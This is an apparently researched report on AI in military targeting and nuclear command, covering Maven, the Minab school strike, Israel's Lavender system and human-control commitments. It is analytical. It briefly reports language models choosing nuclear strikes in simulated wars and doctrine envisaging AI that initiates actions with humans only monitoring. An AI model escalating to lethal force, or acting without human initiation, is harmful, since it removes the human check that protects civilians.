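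Other intelligence specialists then vet the folder by checking whether the evidence supports the identification. Next, the targeting staff validate the target by asking whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Military lawyers advise them on whether the building is a military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The commander then makes the decision.

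Staff also compare the target with a no-strike list of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. The 2009 version of the Chairman's instruction, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, had five levels. At the lower levels, planners look for civilian buildings within the weapon's reach, then ask whether a smaller bomb or a different fuze would spare them. At the fifth, they accept that civilians may die and estimate how many, using typical day and night occupancy figures for each kind of building. If the folder lists a school as a warehouse, planners will use the figures for a warehouse.

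The U.S. Air Force's *AFI14-417* (2026), an instruction dated 8 June, makes these estimates one of the targeting duties of individual units. Units can apply through the chain of command for waivers of the instruction's requirements, but no commander can waive the law of war.

American doctrine assigns approval by post rather than rank. The joint force commander normally approves the prioritized list of targets, and may delegate that power to a subordinate such as the air commander. In the Iran campaign the joint force commander was Admiral Brad Cooper, the four-star head of Central Command. Politically sensitive targets, or attacks likely to kill more civilians than a limit set in the rules of engagement, can go up to the secretary of defense or the President.

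The limits can also change. According to more than a dozen current and former national security personnel interviewed for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), the Trump administration lowered the authorisation level for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. Such changes would leave in place a rule that a human must approve each strike, even if that human were now more junior and had more strikes to consider.

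A planned target may go through these checks over months or years. Forces have much less time to attack a missile launcher that has just driven out of a tunnel, so they run the same checks on such "dynamic" targets in minutes, and the rules of engagement name an officer who can approve the attack immediately. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) reports that a 1 May revision of the service's targeting doctrine describes dynamic targeting as a process and not a type of mission. The revision also added requirements on reducing civilian harm.

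### How officers use Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 because American drones and satellites were collecting far more images than analysts could look at. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. Maven's computer-vision models scan the images first and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. By 2024, Central Command's version of the platform drew on 179 sources of data.

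An analyst accepts or rejects the label in the yellow box. If she accepts it, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other assets that could hit the target, and a user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Users can now also use large language models to question the data in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft courses of action.

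In this arrangement a person still selects the target, so a human is in the loop, but the software has already influenced what she sees. She can reject a yellow box that the model drew around a school bus, but she is unlikely to look for a launcher in the thousands of images where it marked nothing, or to ask why the software ranked one weapon third.

Maven's supporters have good evidence that it saves labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 soldiers matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the figures it gives cover speed and staffing, not how often an approved target turned out to be the wrong one. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimated that analysts used to spend 97 percent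 of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If he is right, most of the labour saved was clerical, but people doing clerical work sometimes catch errors, such as a photograph that doesn't match its caption.

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, with its own place in the budget. Palantir claims that the number of users doubles every six months. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, so at that rate it would have had about 80,000 a year later.

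### The April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine

The revised Joint Publication 3-60 has a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions", and predicts a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries' AI may require the armed forces to adopt "completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon approved the document in April without announcing it, and Bloomberg revealed the changes in June. The document is unclassified but not public.

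"Initiates actions" could mean that software sends a drone to photograph a suspected launcher, opens a target folder or assigns an aircraft to the job, none of which kills anybody. It could also mean that software starts an attack. In each case the human would move from in the loop to on the loop, and the action would go ahead unless a person objected. Suppose an officer oversees 60 actions an hour and a phone call distracts him for five minutes. Five actions would wait for him if he had to initiate them, but all five would go ahead if the software initiated them.

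The directive's rules on senior review would still cover a weapon whose software selected and engaged targets. But if software initiated every step before the weapon's release and left only the release to a person, the new approach could spread widely without that review.

The document also warns that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and that relying on AI exclusively "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines. According to Bloomberg, the document doesn't supply those guidelines. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting says automation is "not a replacement for human thinking", and commanders remain responsible for complying with the law whatever tools they use.

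A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in response that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing the present, while the disputed passage is about the future, so both could be accurate. The official's wording also lets the Pentagon decide which decisions are "critical", and no published Pentagon rule requires the practice the official described.

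The Joint Staff called the revision significant and said it came from a multi-year process. The war with Iran had begun two months earlier, and an error at the start of the war killed more children than any other American targeting error this century. It is not clear whether any of the changes were made in response to the war.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Other counts differ, with Iranian state media reporting 168 children and 14 teachers dead.

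The Pentagon has not published its own investigation. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to Secretary Hegseth wanted to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. Most details therefore come from unnamed officials, who may have reasons to blame a machine, a rival office or a superior.

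They agree that the basic mistake was in American records, which still listed the school building as part of a naval facility. The school and a Revolutionary Guard base shared one compound in 2013, but by 2016 satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and wrote a remark in a digital intelligence tool. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that nobody had connected that tool to the official database for developing targets. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but none of them updated the database.

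The targeting platform did flag some Iranian records as old and in need of review, but senior commanders approved strikes on some of those targets anyway, according to CNN's reporting in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Two of CNN's three sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, adds that analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first. That order makes some military sense because launchers move, but a building's record can also become outdated if the building is turned into a school.

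Two further checks might have caught the error. The civilian-protection staff, by then few in number, never reviewed the site. The Pentagon had assigned around 200 people to reducing civilian harm before the administration cut about 90 percent of the effort. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few posts. Human reviewers would also normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to former military officials cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for a computer to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

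One outdated entry could defeat several checks at once, because the checks might not be independent of one another. A lawyer reading a file about a naval facility would have seen no mention of a school. An estimate of civilian deaths would have started from the people usually found in a military building. Staff comparing the target with the no-strike list would have found the school there only if someone had added it.

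### What part AI played at Minab

Nothing published shows that an AI system mistook the Minab school for a military building or chose by itself to attack it. The misidentification was years old and was stored in a database that people maintained. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* distinguishes an AI that decides from an AI built into a human process. Anthropic's language model Claude was part of Maven, but it "does not directly create targets", according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. It helps find points of interest for intelligence officers.

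*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used the AI system Maven in the wider campaign to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons for them. The public doesn't know whether Maven moved the Minab compound up the target list, or whether planners would have struck it on the first day anyway.

The most specific accusation is that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on AI, and on Maven in particular, to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* attributes this claim to officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both statements are true, officers thought the platform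 was checking for bad records, Palantir thought that was someone else's job, and nobody was doing it.

Albergotti's sources blamed people in March, and Bloomberg's sources criticised reliance on AI in September. These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because trusting a program to make a check it doesn't make is a human mistake. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the original error, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That seems right for a tool built for the purpose and connected to the right data. But adding AI to the existing process might not have helped, because commanders had already set aside warnings that the process produced.

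For this reason, Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) considers the question of whether an AI misidentified the school too narrow on its own, and treats the software as one part of a larger system of people, data and procedures. The objection is sound, but it could also be used to excuse everyone involved. Somebody still approved a target whose record was out of date. The Pentagon could disclose who approved it, what warning the officer saw and whether any rule required a fresh check, without revealing how Maven works.

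Central Command has responded by tightening its procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports. A Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, describes dozens of changes to Maven, including new public data on where civilians are and checks on what a building is used for. It also says that some defence officials and experts privately think a repeat is still quite likely. The Intercept (2026) reports that the military increased its use of AI, including Maven, for targeting and for reducing civilian harm while the Pentagon was cutting staff at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

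An automatic comparison with public maps might well have caught this school. But officers may assume that any building without a flag is safe to hit, which is close to what the investigators say went wrong. A warning also does little if a commander in a hurry can dismiss it. It would be safer to block any target with an expired record until a named analyst had rechecked it. That would have meant fewer targets on the first day, but the administration had demanded an overwhelming assault.

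A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, but its finding isn't binding. A US House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee its final report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon may be able to avoid that deadline easily, because it says the investigation is still under way.

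### Lavender in Gaza

According to the officials, people at Minab relied on software to catch a human mistake. In Gaza, the Israeli army reportedly relied on people to catch software mistakes but gave them very little time to do it.

The main source is *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham published by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023 and had worked with AI targeting. They described a system called Lavender that had learned the traits of known militants and looked for them in other people. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants and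 possible targets.

That total depended on the score officers set as the threshold for counting a person as a militant. A lower threshold produced more targets and, presumably, more mistakes.

Lavender marked people, and another system, the Gospel, proposed buildings. A third, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, where the army often bombed him. According to two of the officers, in the first weeks the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. A strike on a correctly identified militant could therefore kill his whole family.

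About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent of Lavender's identifications were correct. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added only a "stamp of approval". He mainly checked that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women members. This check would miss the error if a militant's phone now belonged to another man, such as his brother.

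The army rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, saying that it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in the army's additional restrictions.

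Part of this dispute is about words, since a database that combines sources and attaches a score to each person could fit both descriptions. The more important disagreement is over what analysts did next. They had a written duty to verify each target but may not have carried it out under pressure, and the testimony of six anonymous officers may not describe how every unit behaved. Logs of how long each review took and how it ended would settle much of the argument, but the army has not released any.

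Later reporting has added detail without settling the question. In 2025 an Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the only incriminating evidence in several people's files was a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which was a list of at least 1,000 school pupils taking an exam. The officer caught the error because he opened the spreadsheet and understood it, which is hard to do in 20 seconds. The Guardian and +972 also reported that year that Israel's signals intelligence unit was building a language model trained on intercepted Palestinian conversations, and that it had stored a huge archive of phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Some of their sources said officers had used the archive to research targets for air strikes. That September, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

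### Twenty seconds per name

If officers reviewed all 37,000 names at the reported speed, the work would have taken

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours.

Ten officers working eight hours a day could have finished it in less than three days. With the reported error rate of 10 percent,

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 people

would have been on the list by mistake.

The army had thousands of intelligence staff and could have spent longer than 20 seconds on each name. At ten minutes a name, the same list would have taken about 6,170 hours, or roughly fifteen working days for 50 officers. That is a significant delay in a war, and ten minutes may still be too short to decide whether a person may be killed.

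The calculation shows that an army can satisfy a rule requiring human approval almost without slowing down. An officer could approve every name on the list, and it would be true that a human had been in the loop. But the officer would have had time to confirm only one or two facts for each name, not to read intercepted messages, compare sources or consider whether a phone had changed hands.

These figures can't show how many people died because of Lavender's errors. The figure of 37,000 counts people the system marked, and the army did not attack all of them. The 20 seconds come from an officer describing his own work, and others may have taken longer or relied on colleagues who had already studied the file. If the error rate came from a sample of 400 names, sampling error alone would put the true rate anywhere between about 7 and 13 percent, or 2,600 to 4,800 people. A change in the threshold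 after the test would make even that range unreliable. An officer defending Lavender would want to compare its mistakes with those analysts would have made without it, but we don't know how many they would have made.

More time doesn't guarantee a better decision either. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He had relied on several reports that agreed with one another, without any AI system. Ramos opposes letting machines make such decisions, but thinks software that pointed out contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome. An officer with a Lavender score would have had even less information, because a single number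 doesn't show whether the sources behind it disagree. That adds to the risk of automation bias, which researchers have also studied in experiments with simulated crises.

The share of names that reviewers reject would be a better measure of their work than the time they take. If a tenth of the names on a list are wrong, reviewers who catch every mistake will reject about one name in ten, and reviewers who catch half will reject about one in twenty. A rejection rate near zero on such a list would mean that they were approving almost all of the wrong names, whether they spent 20 seconds or 20 minutes on each. Armed forces could publish the rate without identifying any targets, but neither the United States nor Israel has done so.

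## Keeping a person in the decision to use nuclear weapons

American nuclear policy, unlike the Pentagon's rules for conventional weapons, commits the government to keeping a human in the loop when a President decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Several other governments have made similar commitments. Some of these commitments cover only the final decision, while others also cover the officers who tell a leader whether an attack is under way. The difference matters because a leader with a few minutes to decide will depend almost entirely on what those officers report.

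### From a warning to a launch

The President alone can order American forces to use nuclear weapons. He would normally consult the secretary of defense and senior officers, but he doesn't need their agreement or Congress's. Drozdenko (2022), in *Biden’s Nuclear Posture Review Fails to Reduce the Nuclear Threat*, criticised President Biden for keeping this sole authority.

A President who wanted to use nuclear weapons first could take days to decide, but if sensors reported incoming missiles, he would have only minutes to decide whether to launch before they landed. Land-based missiles take about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States. The U.S. government doesn't publish a timetable for its response, so the times below are rough. Most follow estimates by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command for decades.

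| Step | What happens | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites pick up the heat of the missiles' engines | Within about a minute of launch |
| Assessment | Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) judge whether the attack is real | Up to 3 minutes |
| Briefing | Senior officers reach the President and describe his options | From 30 seconds to a few minutes |
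| Decision | The President chooses an option or waits | About 6 minutes, possibly less |
| Authentication | The President reads a code from a card, and an officer at the Pentagon's command centre checks it | Under a minute |
| Order and crew action | The command centre sends a coded order, and crews verify it and launch | About 5 minutes after the decision for land-based missiles, 15 for submarines |

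A submarine could fire from much closer. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for arms control, warned in *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review* that the President could have ten minutes between the first warning and the first explosions. The assessment and the briefing would take up some of that time.

Several people act after the President decides, but they don't check whether he is right. The code on his card proves only that the caller is the President. In an underground control centre, two officers compare the codes in the order with codes from a locked safe, then turn their launch switches together. Crews at two separate centres normally have to do this before the missiles launch. An officer may refuse a plainly unlawful order, but a crew that receives a valid message has no satellite data and no time to ask for any.

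Other people and their machines shape the decision before the President makes it. Sensor software distinguishes missile engines from fires and sunlight. Analysts estimate how many missiles are coming and what they will hit. Usually years in advance, planners write the options he can choose from and estimate how many people each would kill. AI could do part of each task while the President still made the decision himself.

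### The promises and their scope

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise. In July 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on using nuclear weapons. A month earlier, Britain had promised in its defence AI strategy to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI it used in its strategic systems. This promise is narrower because a prime minister could keep political control while relying on software for all information about an attack.

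The Pentagon repeated the joint commitment that October in the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), its public statement of nuclear policy. The Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the officers at NORAD. But the review doesn't define "critical". The term clearly covers an officer telling the President that an attack is real. It might also cover a program that discards weak sensor readings before any officer sees them, or the Pentagon might regard that as ordinary data processing.

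A posture review is also easy to replace, because it records one administration's policy. The Biden administration repeated the rule as a prohibition in its 2024 framework for AI in national security, but it had less success spreading the commitment abroad. In February 2023 the State Department included the nuclear sentence in a draft declaration on military AI. The final version that November, which dozens of other states joined, omitted it.

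The agreement with China is shorter. President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In The White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made such a statement before. The statement covers the decision but not the information behind it, so either country could keep to it while automating its whole warning system, as long as its leader received the result and made the decision.

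Congress set out its own policy in the defence act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024. Under Section 1638, it is American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the section's three safeguards. The first is the functioning of the weapons, and the second is the validation of messages from commanders, which AI could threaten by forging an order or a voice. The third is "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons.

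"Positive" presumably means that a person has to act, and that silence is not enough. A system that launched unless an officer objected within two minutes would have a human on the loop, but it would violate this principle. The phrase also presupposes that the President makes the decision. It requires human action in the "execution" of his decisions but, unlike the posture review, does not mention informing them, so the steps before the decision are not protected in the same way.

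Descriptions of section 1638 often make it sound stronger than it is. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, presented it as a directive to keep nuclear weapons under "meaningful human control", a phrase that the policy statement doesn't use. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treated it as the policy that Biden and Xi had agreed on in Lima. The statute is compatible with that agreement, which was about making the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it mostly deals with how the decision is carried out.

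The section's legal force is also limited. Its title in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, begins "Sense of Congress", the usual label for an opinion that Congress records without ordering anyone to act on it. The policy statement goes a little further, but it uses "should not", which is weaker than "may not". The section doesn't name an official who must approve AI in nuclear systems or require a report to Congress if the policy changes. It has no waiver because it imposes no duty to waive. A bill now before Congress would add a ban.

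### What China and Russia have said

China's commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons rests on the Lima statement. The official Chinese summary of the meeting included the same commitment as the American one, according to *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), a Reuters report published by BusinessLIVE. But China has not published a rule applying the principle within its own forces, or joined the wider Western commitment on informing decisions.

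China also has a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. That policy would give limited protection against a false alarm, because leaders who wrongly believed that missiles were on their way would think they were striking second. The danger depends on whether China would fire before any missiles landed. BusinessLIVE reports that the Pentagon expected China to increase its operational warheads from about 500 to more than 1,000 by 2030, and to keep many of its weapons at higher readiness. Forces that can launch quickly let a leader act on a warning alone.

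Russia has made no comparable public promise about AI. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, urged Russia and China to match the Western commitment. China partly did so six months later. Russia's nuclear doctrine, which President Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. But it lists reliable data about a ballistic missile launch against Russia among the conditions for using them, and it puts no limit on AI in the systems that would produce those data.

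Russia inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, which complicates the idea of a human decision. According to former Soviet officers, leaders could activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, authority to retaliate would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. Humans would still act twice, once to activate the system and once to launch. But the leaders would have acted before any attack, and the officers would depend on the sensors to infer that their leaders were probably dead.

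### The talks of late 2026

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI three times in 2026, but neither government has published a text from those meetings that repeats the 2024 Lima statement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Beijing in May, they agreed to open a dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* noted that little cooperation had followed the 2024 statement until then. In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the Chinese readout added that "AI must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification, and regards them as confidence-building measures, which rivals use to avoid misunderstandings, rather than arms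 control.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The promise would presumably cover a nuclear strike. It is broader than the one from Lima because it also includes conventional war, but "involved" is weaker than "control", since an officer who merely started the software would be involved.

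It is also unclear how firmly China has accepted this version. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called for ensuring that AI always remains under human control but did not mention military or nuclear decisions in that line. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement Bessent described appeared in no written statement after the talks. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

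The leaders did talk about nuclear weapons in Shenzhen. Bessent mentioned a "very robust discussion" about containing their growth, but separately from the understanding on AI, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Trump, Xi and Putin also jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. Croucher's list of the declaration's commitments, in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026), includes reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, but not AI. The proposed dialogue would still be a natural place to ask Russia for the promise it hasn't made.

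### Petrov and the five missiles

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow just after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Relations between the two countries were very bad because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before, killing all 269 people aboard.

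Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles when it had more than a thousand. He also didn't fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars, which would have detected real missiles a few minutes later, showed nothing. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

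Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, but he had no authority to launch anything, and the officers above him could still have noticed that the radars had detected nothing. His job was to tell them whether the warning was real. The 2022 Western promise covers that kind of work, but the Lima statement doesn't. A rule that protected only the final decision would have let the Soviet Union replace him with a program that passed on every high-reliability alarm, because its leader would still have decided what to do.

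Petrov's case is weaker evidence for relying on human judgment in general. He later said he had been about 50-50 that night on whether the warning was real. He had trained as an engineer, and he thought some of his colleagues, who were career soldiers, would have reported an attack. His reasoning about the five missiles might also have been wrong, since an attacker could begin with a small strike on command centres. A different officer on that shift might have passed on the warning under the same rule about human control.

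### What an alarm is worth

Petrov's doubts were more reasonable than they may seem, because most alarms about a very rare event are false even when the sensor is good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000. A warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm on a night without an attack.

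Over ten million such nights there would be about 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. An officer who saw an alarm would therefore be looking at a real attack in 99 cases out of roughly 10,099. Bayes' rule, which gives the chance of an event in light of new evidence, leads to the same answer:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

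After the alarm, the chance of an attack is about 1 percent. That is nearly a thousand times higher than before the alarm, but still small. An official who told the President that the system was "99 percent accurate" would be giving the share of real attacks it detects, not the chance that an alarm is real.

The result depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. In a severe crisis, intelligence officers might put the chance of an attack that night at 1 in 1,000, and the same alarm would then imply about a 50 percent chance that an attack was under way. Some of this increase is justified, because states are more likely to attack in a crisis. But if the officers had overestimated the danger beforehand, they would also overestimate the chance that the alarm was real.

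Now suppose that a radar with the same error rates checks the satellite's alarm, starting again from 1 in 100,000.

- If the radar also reports missiles, and its mistakes are independent of the satellite's, the chance of a real attack rises to about 91 percent.
- If the radar sees nothing when it should see missiles, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000.
- If half of the satellite's false alarms also produce a false alarm from the radar, perhaps because the same software processes both signals, a second alarm raises the chance only to about 2 percent.

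A President in the last case would hear that two systems had confirmed the attack, although the second had added almost no evidence. NORAD came close to this in November 1979, when a training exercise got into its live computers and showed a massive Soviet attack. Several American command posts saw the same missiles because they all received data from NORAD. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack, and dismissed the warning within minutes.

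Like the radar, a person in the loop is useful only if they add information about whether an alarm is real in time for the decision. An officer who sees only an alarm and a reliability score has no good reason to accept or reject it. If he rejected every alarm in the invented example, he would be right 99 percent of the time but would miss every real attack. He can do better if he has raw sensor data, knows how an attack would probably look or can call another station. He also needs enough time to use these, just as a radar that takes eight minutes to confirm or rule out an attack can't help a President who believes he has to decide in six.

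The planned channel between Washington and Beijing could supply another kind of evidence. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that news of an AI incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Promptly admitting that a program had malfunctioned might stop the other side from treating the incident as the start of an attack. A denial would be less convincing, since a real attacker would also deny responsibility.

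### Whether AI would give leaders more time

A rule that covers only the launch still lets AI shape almost everything the President knows. Suppose one program combines satellite and radar data and reports a 97 percent chance of attack, and a second ranks his options and puts a large strike on missile silos first. The President makes the final choice, but he has only six minutes and no way to question either result. This arrangement would satisfy both section 1638 and the Lima statement. Automation bias would make the ranking hard to resist, and language models have chosen nuclear strikes in some simulated wars.

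Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that the United States and China both showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The public can't see how far this has gone. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop section 1638, explains that American policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep the final say.

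Supporters of that approach argue that banning AI from warning systems would make mistakes more likely. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, argued in October 2024 that AI could help leaders by processing information faster, although it must never make the decision for them. A program trained to recognise sunlight on clouds might have prevented Petrov's alarm. If AI cut the false-alarm rate in the invented example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the chance that an alarm meant a real attack would rise from about 1 percent to about 9 percent. If AI also cut the assessment time from three minutes to one, the President could have eight minutes to decide instead of six.

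These gains are possible but would be difficult to confirm. Nobody has a record of real nuclear missile attacks on which to train or test the software, so developers have to rely on simulations, test launches and past false alarms. They could measure how often the software mistook sunlight for a missile, but not how well it would recognise an attack designed to deceive it. Officers might also trust each alarm more than they should if alarms became rarer, because even with the improved system in the example, about ten out of eleven alarms would be false.

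The President might not get the extra minutes either. Commanders could use them to gather more evidence, or they could ask for an earlier decision so that they could launch before incoming missiles hit. An opponent would also respond. If AI made it easier to find China's mobile missiles, for example, Chinese leaders might worry about losing them in a first strike and prepare to launch sooner. American officers would then have better information, but the risk of a Chinese launch would be higher.

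The case for AI is stronger when it adds a check than when it replaces one. A program could flag disagreements between satellite and radar data while officers kept access to both. It could also flag reports that came from the same source. Letting the same program produce the only assessment that reached the President would be riskier. Even the safer use carries a risk, because an enemy who learned what triggered the program's warnings could try to make a real attack look like an error. The Lima statement doesn't distinguish between these uses, though the 2022 Western wording could if governments agreed on which actions were "critical".

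Some experts want the United States and China to settle these details together. The Straits Times reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries would not use the term for different levels of automation. He also wants explicit bans on AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems. Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on such systems. Banning those attacks would matter even if both countries kept humans in control of their own weapons, because a country whose warning network suddenly failed might think missiles were about to follow.

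Each government would have trouble checking that the other was keeping such promises. It can count missile silos in satellite images, but the images can't show whether an officer or a program wrote the assessment a leader receives, and neither government is likely to let its rival inspect the software.

A simpler way for a President to gain time is to wait and see whether anything explodes before ordering a response. He could do this because submarines at sea would probably survive an attack. In the 2022 posture review, the Pentagon stated that American nuclear forces "are postured to withstand an initial attack", and the Union of Concerned Scientists, otherwise critical of the review, welcomed this. The United States could lose many of its land-based missiles by waiting, and an attack on Washington might kill the President before he gave an order. But if the alarm was false, he would find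 out within about half an hour, without relying on software.

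## AI advice on going to war: missing rules and experimental evidence

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, have said in some form that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). But hardly any published rules cover AI that advises leaders on starting, widening or ending a conventional war.

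### What the rules leave out

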